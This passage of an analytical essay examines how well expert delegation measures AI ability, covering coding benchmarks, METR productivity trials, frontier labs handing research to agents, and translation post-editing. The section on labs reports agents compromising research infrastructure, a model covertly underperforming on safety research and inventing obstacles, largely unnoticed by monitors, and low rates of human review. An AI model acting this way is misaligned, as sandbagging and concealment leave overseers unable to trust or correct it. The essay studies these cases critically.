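Maintainers could also disagree with a benchmark because the benchmark is wrong. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark). In most of the flawed problems, the tests required details that the description never gave. One set of tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that gave the function a different name failed.

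Flaws like these make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found an error that inflates their scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or the exact wording for some problems, so they must have seen those problems in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

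It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so its score partly measures something other than correct solutions.

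Overly strict tests could have inflated METR's 24-point gap, though they cannot explain why maintainers rejected patches that passed. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of the problems. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests wrongly fail patches more often than that, at least on hard problems. If so, maintainers would have accepted some of the patches METR counted as rejected, and the true gap is smaller.

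### What happens to agents' code in real projects

Several studies have tracked what happens to agents' pull requests in real projects. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) looked at changes meant to improve a program's performance, such as its speed. Projects merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of people's. The median time to merge was under two minutes for agents' pull requests and more than two and a half hours for people's. Two minutes is hardly enough to review a change. The developers who ran the agents may have checked the code before opening the pull request, but some may have merged it unread.

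*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which also studied performance fixes, found a much larger difference, with 41% of agents' pull requests merged and 80% of people's. Almost all of that difference arises because human programmers often merge their own work. People other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the human ones. This comparison is imperfect because the person who merges an agent's patch may have requested it. Still, the overall merge rates don't show that reviewers found the agents' work half as good.

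The same study measured the performance of 30 agent-written fixes that maintainers had merged, and 9 of them brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Many of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had made it faster. FrontierCode screens out such tests by running them on the original code, where they have to fail. A reviewer can see bad style by reading, but has to measure code to know whether it is faster, and the study suggests that many reviewers didn't measure it.

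Checking AI's work also takes time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, which adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose after firms adopted agents, but software output rose by less. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become the bottleneck. The extra review used up part of the time the agents had saved.

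### A trial that timed developers

METR's other experiment measured how much AI helped people who were free to use it or not. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, most taking two hours or less, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

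METR measured the percentage change in time,

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. Across 246 tasks, S was +19%, so the developers took longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes by hand, they thought they had finished in 80 minutes when they had really taken 119. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked for forecasts were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

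Developers in the AI condition could always decide not to use AI, so those who judged its usefulness correctly should not have been slower there on average. The developers therefore overestimated how much time AI saved them when they chose to use it. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the difference AI made.

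The developers may have been getting something other than speed. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, and one said that working with AI "felt like less effort". It can make sense to use a slower tool if it makes the work easier. The developers may also have done more on the tasks where they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work on those tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither possibility explains why they thought they had been faster.

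METR found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their own projects so well that AI could add little, and the projects were large and full of unwritten rules that the models didn't know. The AI's suggestions were unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of them and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output. They supervised the AI closely, and three-quarters said they read every line of its code. The finished work seemed to be about as good with AI as without.

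METR stresses that the trial's sample was small and unusual, with sixteen developers working on exceptionally mature projects. The models are also long out of date. The trial is still good evidence that experienced professionals can misjudge what AI does for them, even after many hours of using it.

### Tasks that developers would not do without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who recorded more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and gave reasons not to trust them.

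| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means AI saved time. Both later intervals include zero, so AI may have saved no time. The ten returning developers chose to come back, so they may differ from the six who did not.

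The larger problem was that developers had become unwilling to give up AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks made the problem worse.

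A simple model shows why the pay matters. Suppose METR pays P dollars an hour, a developer values her time at v dollars an hour, and a task would take her h hours by hand or a hours with AI. If she keeps the task out of the trial, she does it with AI at a cost of va. If she submits it, she has an even chance of either condition, and METR pays her for the hours she works. Her average gain is then ½(P − v)(h + a), which will be negative if she values her time at more than METR pays. She should submit the task only if this is better than −va, which simplifies to

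P(h + a) > v(h − a).

If her time is worth $100 an hour and METR pays $150, the condition always holds, so she submits everything. If METR pays $50, it holds only when h is less than 3a, so she withholds every task that AI would speed up more than threefold, including the one that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI.

Now suppose she has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves six minutes on eight of them and an hour and a half on the other two. At $50 an hour she submits only the eight, and METR finds a saving of 5%. Over all ten tasks, AI would have cut her time from 20 hours to 16.2, a saving of 19%. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it doesn't correct for the ones she left out. Recruiting more developers like her would make the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

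The same bias arises if the people who gain most from AI stay out of the trial altogether. Another problem was that some developers submitted tasks and then didn't finish them when the coin flip ruled out AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

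METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the time AI saved. That conclusion depends on developers correctly judging which tasks AI helps with, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. If they withheld tasks on which they only imagined a large saving, leaving those tasks out would bias the estimate much less.

The tasks they did submit provide a partial check. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and found an overall saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative about where AI would help, though TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no margins of error. Assuming that half of the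 tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains, TFD estimated a saving of about 20%. This rough, deliberately high estimate is still only about as large as the saving that developers in the first trial believed they were getting.

METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that it believes recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

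### Judging code and judging speed

The maintainers and the timed developers were all experienced, but they had very different evidence. A maintainer deciding on a patch can check the code for faults, while a developer who finishes a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken by hand. This may be why the timed developers could reject more than half of the AI's suggestions and still think it was saving them time. This difference suggests that refusals to sign off on a particular piece of work are better evidence about AI than a general willingness to use it. Sign-off is still only as reliable as the check behind it, as the merged performance fixes show.

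People's estimates of AI's benefit have grown since then. In a survey that METR (2026) ran from February to April, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, which would save 67% of their time. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

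METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. It could see published work from two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating. The typical respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. This is close to a direct measure of how much people rely on AI, but nobody had to give up the money. METR considers it weak evidence because Claude estimated the salaries and employers, not employees, receive most of the value of faster work.

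METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem of refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All of them had eight hours to speed up the same program, which adjusts an AI model through further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, nobody could hold back the work that AI does best. But the study covers one task and compares two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working by hand. To measure that, METR has suggested shorter experiments with higher pay, which should bring back some of the tasks that developers withheld at $50 an hour.

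## AI companies handing over their own research

Researchers at AI companies have fewer reasons to avoid delegating to AI than almost any other professionals. They know the models better than outsiders do, often use them before the public can, and need no license for their work. They also have much to gain from delegating, because their employers are competing to build the next model. If experts' choices about what to delegate are a good measure of what AI can do, those choices should be most reliable for these researchers.

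*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, collects what the companies have published about handing their research to AI agents. It separates three functions that a company can hand over. Agents can do the work, such as writing code and preparing training data. They can review other agents' work for harmful behavior or poor quality. And they can make decisions, either about which research to pursue or about costly steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. Agents now do most of the work and AI monitors do most of the safety review, but people still make the major decisions.

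### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic describes AI's role in its own research using a scale that Epoch AI published with a list of more than sixty AI research tasks modeled on O\*NET. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works fully autonomously. At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, and people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At level 4, "AI leads", agents do most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct course and approve the result.

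In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Agents did roughly another two-thirds under close direction, bringing the total to more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged.

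The code figure is the most striking of these but the least informative about delegation, because a person may have specified, tested and read every line Claude wrote. Even the 26% is supervised use by definition, since people approve the results. How much of it amounts to delegation depends on how carefully they check the results before approving them.

The models improved between February and August, but probably not 26-fold. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies that the length of tasks they could finish roughly tripled. Many research tasks may be about equally hard, so a moderate gain in ability could bring many of them within reach at once. Staff may also have become used to giving agents bigger jobs. Someone also has to judge whether a person's direction was close enough to count as collaboration, so a small change in working habits could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4.

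OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. It counts eight hours of running time as one agent workday and includes agents that other agents launch. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure had reached 5.7 by November. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the August figure means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, not that agents did three people's work. Ten agents that each spend an hour failing to fix the same bug add as much to the total as ten that each spend an hour fixing a different bug.

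OpenAI also found that, over six months, the agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes the company's November update, which found that success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. On their own, they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours.

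Researchers' use of agents partly matches these results. Between January and August, OpenAI saw agents used notably more for monitoring training runs and for technical help. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. But a decision to drop a project might fit in one sentence while the project's code fills thousands of lines, so planning would make up a small share of the text even if agents did all of it.

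Researchers' requests for help from colleagues are better evidence of reliance on agents. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. These researchers could have asked an expert for free but asked an agent instead. They could also tell quickly whether the answer was right by checking whether the experiment ran.

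### What Anthropic's staff said they could hand over

In August 2025, a year before it measured the 26%, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in depth (Anthropic, 2025). Respondents used Claude constantly, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. They tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. They mostly kept strategic thinking and design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the company.

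The two measures must count different things, so together they don't show that delegation rose from somewhere under 20% to 26% in a year. Anthropic's own figure for February 2026, six months after the survey and with better models, was less than 1%, and staff can hardly have become so much less able to delegate in that time. An engineer who has Claude rename a function throughout a project has fully delegated a small chore, but the larger task it belongs to may still count as collaboration. Respondents may also have differed over whether they could take a quick look at the result and still count the work as "fully" delegated.

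Surveys of this kind have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and Anthropic's framing. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The experienced developers it had timed also misjudged AI's effect.

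### Why people review so little

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 transcripts a week, at most one in a million of that total. Pistillo and colleagues interpret a March 2026 OpenAI report to mean that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the agents' internal coding sessions reached a human reviewer.

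These figures cover only dedicated safety review, which looks for harmful or forbidden behavior, and leave out engineers reading what their own agents have written. The transcripts may also be very short. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, and if they produced all the transcripts, the average one would cover three to six minutes of work. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic uses 99.9999% of its agents' research without anyone reading it.

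They do show that the companies rely heavily on AI to decide what people should look at. But the companies would need to do this at that volume however often the agents misbehaved. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 50 million a week would take more than 200,000 full-time reviewers. A company that doubted its agents could run fewer of them, but its competitors might not.

Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change before it merges. A retrospective analysis by Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site. The result is useful because those bugs had gotten past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time. But it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer would miss if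 people stopped checking, and METR's maintainer study suggests that plenty of code can pass automated tests and still be unfit to merge.

Waiting for people is also expensive. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time idle until someone responds, according to an October 2026 company study that Pistillo and colleagues quote. They connect this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share f of a process becomes s times as fast, the speed of the whole process increases by a factor of

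1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

A session has Claude working only 20% of the time, and the rest of the time it is waiting for the researcher. Making Claude ten times as fast would therefore make the session only 1.22 times as fast, while eliminating the waits would make it five times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because a researcher who keeps one session waiting is often busy with another.

In the first section's worked example, if delay raised the cost of a review from $30 to $100, the minimum accuracy at which the professional should delegate the $500 task would fall from 91.8% to 77.4%. An observer would see her start to trust the AI even though it had not improved. The rise in automatic approval among ordinary Claude Code users could have the same cause, and the pressure to avoid delay is stronger in a company that fears losing its lead.

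Some of the companies' statements suggest that people already approve work they haven't properly checked. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They also cite an Anthropic trial in which agents advising people on a research decision were covertly instructed to favor one option, and the people chose it 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced those choices depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

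Pistillo and colleagues propose a test that would help distinguish justified trust from lapsed attention. A company would plant known flaws in its agents' work and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Apollo has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Until one does, a low rate of human review is weak evidence that little goes wrong.

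### The decisions people keep

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Across the leading companies, senior staff and safety committees approve the most consequential steps. But AI is taking over more of the work of directing research. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the company wrote that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a person played.

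Limited ability explains part of this, since the tasks people keep here match the ones AI does badly on in tests. In METR's direct tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that models did much worse on work that needs judgment than on long technical tasks. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside and found, according to Globaia's summary, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

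Fear of what a capable model might do also explains some of the companies' reluctance. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight is uncertainty about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI likewise wrote that it does not yet know how to reach fully automated AI development safely. Better performance would not remove this objection and could strengthen it.

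On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. On August 7, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%. Someone who judged Astra's ability by how much OpenAI used it would have wrongly concluded that the model had become worse, because OpenAI had restricted it out of concern that it was too capable.

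It isn't clear which decisions the companies have committed to reserve for humans. Anthropic told US regulators in November that it was considering a requirement for humans to review and approve certain decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it had not said which ones. If a company later let agents approve their own training runs, outsiders would need to know whether the company had tested the agents' judgment or had just never ruled the step out.

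### A model that did worse work without saying so

The argument from delegation assumes that experts notice when AI does badly. OpenAI's *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) describes a case that the company's monitors mostly missed. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles on some safety research. To find out whether this was more than ordinary failure, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

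The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right, so the problem was largely that the model did not disclose what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

A researcher would struggle to see such a gap in daily work. An item remains unfinished 90% of the time under one description and 84% under the other, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from one failure. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 490 items of each kind, assuming the items were independent. The tasks would also have to be equally hard, which they never are in ordinary use.

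Astra would look less able than it was if researchers stopped giving it safety work because the results were disappointing, and more reliable than it was if they kept delegating because the monitors raised no alarm. Their choices alone would not reveal either mistake. OpenAI found the problem only because its staff were still reading the model's work closely enough to become suspicious.

### What the companies gain from their figures

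Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents whose use they report. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent workdays in an essay about how customers spend more as they find more value in its products. Anthropic also has a political interest. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company published its measurements days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Evidence of rapid automation supports his case and Apollo's argument that governments should require companies to disclose how much they have handed over. These interests don't make the figures false, but each organization chose which ones to publish and how to define them.

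Some figures also sound more impressive than the progress they represent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to. On the forum LessWrong, Kwa, a METR researcher, analyzed what this implies for research, and one point in the discussion was that faster coding lets a team test more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common. If a team spent half its time on essential work other than coding, even instant coding would at most double its output.

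METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. For the assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to Globaia's summary, most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers, so it is better evidence for supervised use than for delegation.

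METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material, which had several plausible explanations.

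## How much translators correct machine translation

AI companies publish little about how much their staff change what agents produce. Translation agencies have recorded for years how much translators change machine translations, and some use these records to set pay. In post-editing, a form of supervised use, a person checks a machine translation against the original and corrects it.

Most machine translation gets no such check. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). Many of those users can't read the original, so they can't correct the translation. Like the novices in Breunig's essay, they delegate without knowing how good the work is. Professional translators can read both languages, so their corrections are better evidence of the translation's quality.

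### Edits and seconds

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, proposed counting the changes needed to turn a machine translation into an acceptable one. In post-editing, the standard form is

edit rate = number of edits / number of words in the corrected text.

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a group of words. Suppose a lease forbids the tenant to leave early, and the machine writes "The tenant may terminate the contract within thirty days". The translator inserts "not". The corrected sentence has ten words, so the edit rate is 10%. Suppose another machine gets the sentence right, but the translator prefers plainer words and changes "terminate" to "end" and "contract" to "lease". The edit rate is 20%, twice the rate for the translation that reversed the meaning.

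Edit rate also doesn't measure thinking time, so a one-word correction counts the same whether it takes a second or ten minutes. Time to Edit is the time a translator spends checking and correcting a passage, divided by its number of words. Translated, a Rome company that sells machine translation, has tracked it since 2011. Its 2022 paper, *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, draws on more than two billion machine suggestions edited by 136,000 freelancers. According to The Next Web (2023), the average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds by January 2023.

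Translated forecast that the average would reach one second in about five years, around 2028. Checking a machine's translation would then take no longer than checking a top professional's translation that needed no changes, a point the company calls "singularity". The forecast extends a straight line that falls by about 0.2 seconds a year, which can't continue for long because the line would reach zero five years later. Translated produced both the data and the forecast, and it benefits if customers believe machines are about to match people.

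Even so, the series captures a change that a yes-or-no record of delegation would miss. These translators checked the machine's work in both 2015 and 2023, but the time they needed fell by 43%. The professional with the $50,000 task in the first section kept reading everything as the AI improved, and a measure like this could have recorded that improvement.

The company's published average leaves out sentences that translators didn't change, sentences that took more than ten seconds a word, jobs for large customers, and all but six widely used languages. Leaving out the unchanged sentences, which are the closest to delegation, may make the series understate progress. Suppose half of all sentences need no change and take one second a word to check, while the other half take three. The published average would be three seconds and the true average two. If the machine improved until 80% of sentences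 needed no change, the true average would fall to 1.4 seconds, but the published one would stay at three. Leaving out the slowest sentences, by contrast, makes the work look quicker than it is.

Time to Edit would also fall if translators started skimming, but Translated says the number of errors left in finished translations hasn't changed significantly. In 2022 it put raw machine output at around 50 errors per thousand words, falling to about 10 after review by one top translator and 5 after review by a second.

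It is hard to tell whether the forecast is on track. Translated's undated page *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* still describes a linear decline. *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), which announced the company's latest model in July, relies on blind human evaluations instead. Neither gives a current Time to Edit.

### What independent studies found

*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analyzed 90 million words that 879 linguists translated at the agency TranslateMedia between January 2019 and June 2021. Translators handled 66% more words per hour when post-editing than when translating from scratch, which saves about 40% of the time per word. The change in speed ranged from a 130% gain for French to English to a 7% loss for English to Swedish.

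Averages could also mislead within a language pair. From English to Polish, post-editing was 18% faster on average, but only because of the fastest 11% of jobs, some of which were recorded at impossible speeds. In the other 89%, post-editors managed 520 words an hour, fewer than translators working from scratch.

At TranslateMedia, a second linguist revises every translation, including those that people wrote from scratch. Linguists typically revised human translations at 1,200 to 3,870 words an hour, or about 0.9 to 3 seconds a word. Translated's one-second target is therefore near the fast end of how quickly professionals check one another. Reaching it would not mean that checking had stopped, because TranslateMedia checks even its best translators.

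The agency's managers chose which jobs went to post-editing, and they tended to pick well-structured, repetitive texts. Post-editing accounted for only about a quarter of the words. Some of the 66% gain probably came from those texts being easier, so the figure doesn't show how much time a machine would save on the rest. Text selection also affects any long-run series, because agencies may send machines harder texts as the machines improve, which would hide part of the improvement.

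Terribile also compared post-editing speed with edit distance, which is like edit rate but counts characters instead of words. More editing went with slower work, but the correlation was moderate (−0.37), and it weakened to −0.19 when it included changes to passages reused from earlier translations. Terribile concluded that agencies shouldn't use edit distance to set pay, as some do. Paying translators more for each change also gives them a reason to make unnecessary ones.

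Pay per word creates the opposite incentive. Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026), a short news item and so only a rough guide, puts post-editing rates at 50% to 70% of what human translation used to pay. At 60% of the old rate, a translator who works 66% faster earns about the same per hour as before. A translator who gets no faster, as in most of the English-to-Polish jobs, loses 40% of her hourly pay unless she reads less carefully. Terribile found that revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts, though the agency's standards and pay for revision were the same. The texts may have been cleaner, or the revisers may have taken less care.

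### Errors that translators left in

A low edit rate can mean that the machine translated well or that the translator missed its mistakes. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, tested this on English research abstracts about language technology, which three engines had translated into French. Sixteen researchers from that field and four people from the translation world, including students and teachers, corrected the translations. On DeepL's output, the translation group's edit rate was 7.1% and the researchers' was 13.8%.

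Annotators then marked the errors in the 24 translations that both groups had corrected. The translators had left 37% of the machine's errors untouched, and the researchers 19%. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators lacked the specialist knowledge to spot some errors, or were following the usual advice to change only what is necessary. Judged by edit rate alone, the machine would have looked better when the translators corrected its work, although they missed more of its errors.

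Some of the editing in the study was also a matter of taste. About a third of the researchers' changes, and a quarter of the translators', were to text that was already correct, and some of these changes introduced new errors. The researchers were encouraged to edit translations of their own papers, and authors may be especially particular about how their work reads.

Post-editors can also become anchored on the draft and keep wording they would not have chosen themselves. The translators changed only 10.6% of the output of eTranslation, the weakest engine, and their corrected versions scored poorly. The researchers changed 24.4% and did well regardless of the engine. This fits anchoring, but there were only four translators, so it could also reflect the habits of one or two of them. The engines were older neural systems, which make more obvious errors than current language models. According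 to Colliander, experts warn that the more natural AI text sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter.

### Machines against human translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which annotators score a human translation alongside machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. In 2025 the organizers chose harder texts and had professionals judge the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top-ranked group in only six of 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, and stronger models have since come out.

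The human translations were ordinary commissioned work. Kim and colleagues examined nine sets and found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the passages, depending on the set. The contest therefore shows that machines often beat a typical professional translation, which is a lower standard than the best a careful translator and reviser can produce together.

The 2026 contest suggests that human correction of machine translation still matters. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model judged the entries. Machine translations that people had post-edited came first or second in every language pair they entered, with an average rank of 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. The rankings may reflect polish, or a preference for translations that follow the structure of the original, as post-edited ones tend to. The paper leaves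 the question to human judges. If they agree with the model, post-edited machine translation is better than both unedited machine translation and human translation from scratch.

Automatic checks are less reliable than a human reader. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used scoring models to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document. About 150 of the 3,277 selected translations were in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian where the task asked for Kazakh, an error that any Kazakh reader would notice immediately. The team then asked GPT-5.5 to correct the selected translations. With the first two sets of instructions, it rewrote more than 99% of the documents, although most needed little correction. An AI post-editor can therefore distort an edit rate at least as much as a person with strong preferences.

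### Texts that still go to a person

Surveys show post-editing becoming the normal way to work. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites a European survey in which the use of machine translation in professional translation businesses rose from over 30% in 2023 to over 50% in 2025. In Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, 90% to 98% of respondents who used machine translation or language models did some post-editing. These are percentages of respondents, so they could include an agency that edits one text in ten and sends out the rest unread.

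A Chinese industry report comes closer to measuring delegation. It found that technology alone delivers nearly 30% of translation jobs and that about 40% combine machine translation with post-editing, according to Peng Tianyang, who heads a school of translation in Beijing and is cited in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). That leaves roughly 30% for other methods, including full human translation.

Peng said that no reputable publisher would print a raw machine translation. He also said that AI handles deep meaning, specialist vocabulary and less common languages badly, and that its quality is unpredictable. The WMT results support him on vocabulary, but literary texts were the easiest kind for the systems in 2025. The English literary text was amateur fiction from the web, so this is weak evidence about how the systems would handle a prize-winning novel. Peng also noted that it is unsettled whether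 a translation made by AI and a person together has copyright, which gives publishers a reason for caution unrelated to quality.

Slator concluded that a lack of confidence had held back AI in 2025 more than a lack of capability. But it also reported that customers had often gone back to people after AI working alone failed. Customers who lose confidence after seeing bad translations are responding to the AI's reliability, so the two explanations overlap.

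Certified translation depends much less on quality. The translator signs a statement that the translation is complete and accurate, which identifies a person responsible for the work, as a lawyer's signature does on a court filing. US immigration rules require this statement for any foreign-language document an applicant submits. The translator must also certify that they are competent to translate into English, but they don't need a license. Other countries are stricter about who may sign. German courts can demand a translation by someone a state has authorized, and Spain's foreign ministry appoints sworn translators.

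Machines translate short, formulaic texts such as birth certificates well, but a better model still can't sign the statement certifying the translation. Changing the rules can remove the need for a translator without any improvement in AI. Since 2019, European Union citizens have been able to attach a standard multilingual form to a birth certificate, and authorities in other member states then usually can't insist on a translation.

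The US rule doesn't say how the translator must produce the text, so she may start from a machine translation. If she changes almost nothing in a thousand birth certificates, her edit rate will be close to zero, but a record of the tasks she delegated will include none of them.

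## Why radiologists still read scans

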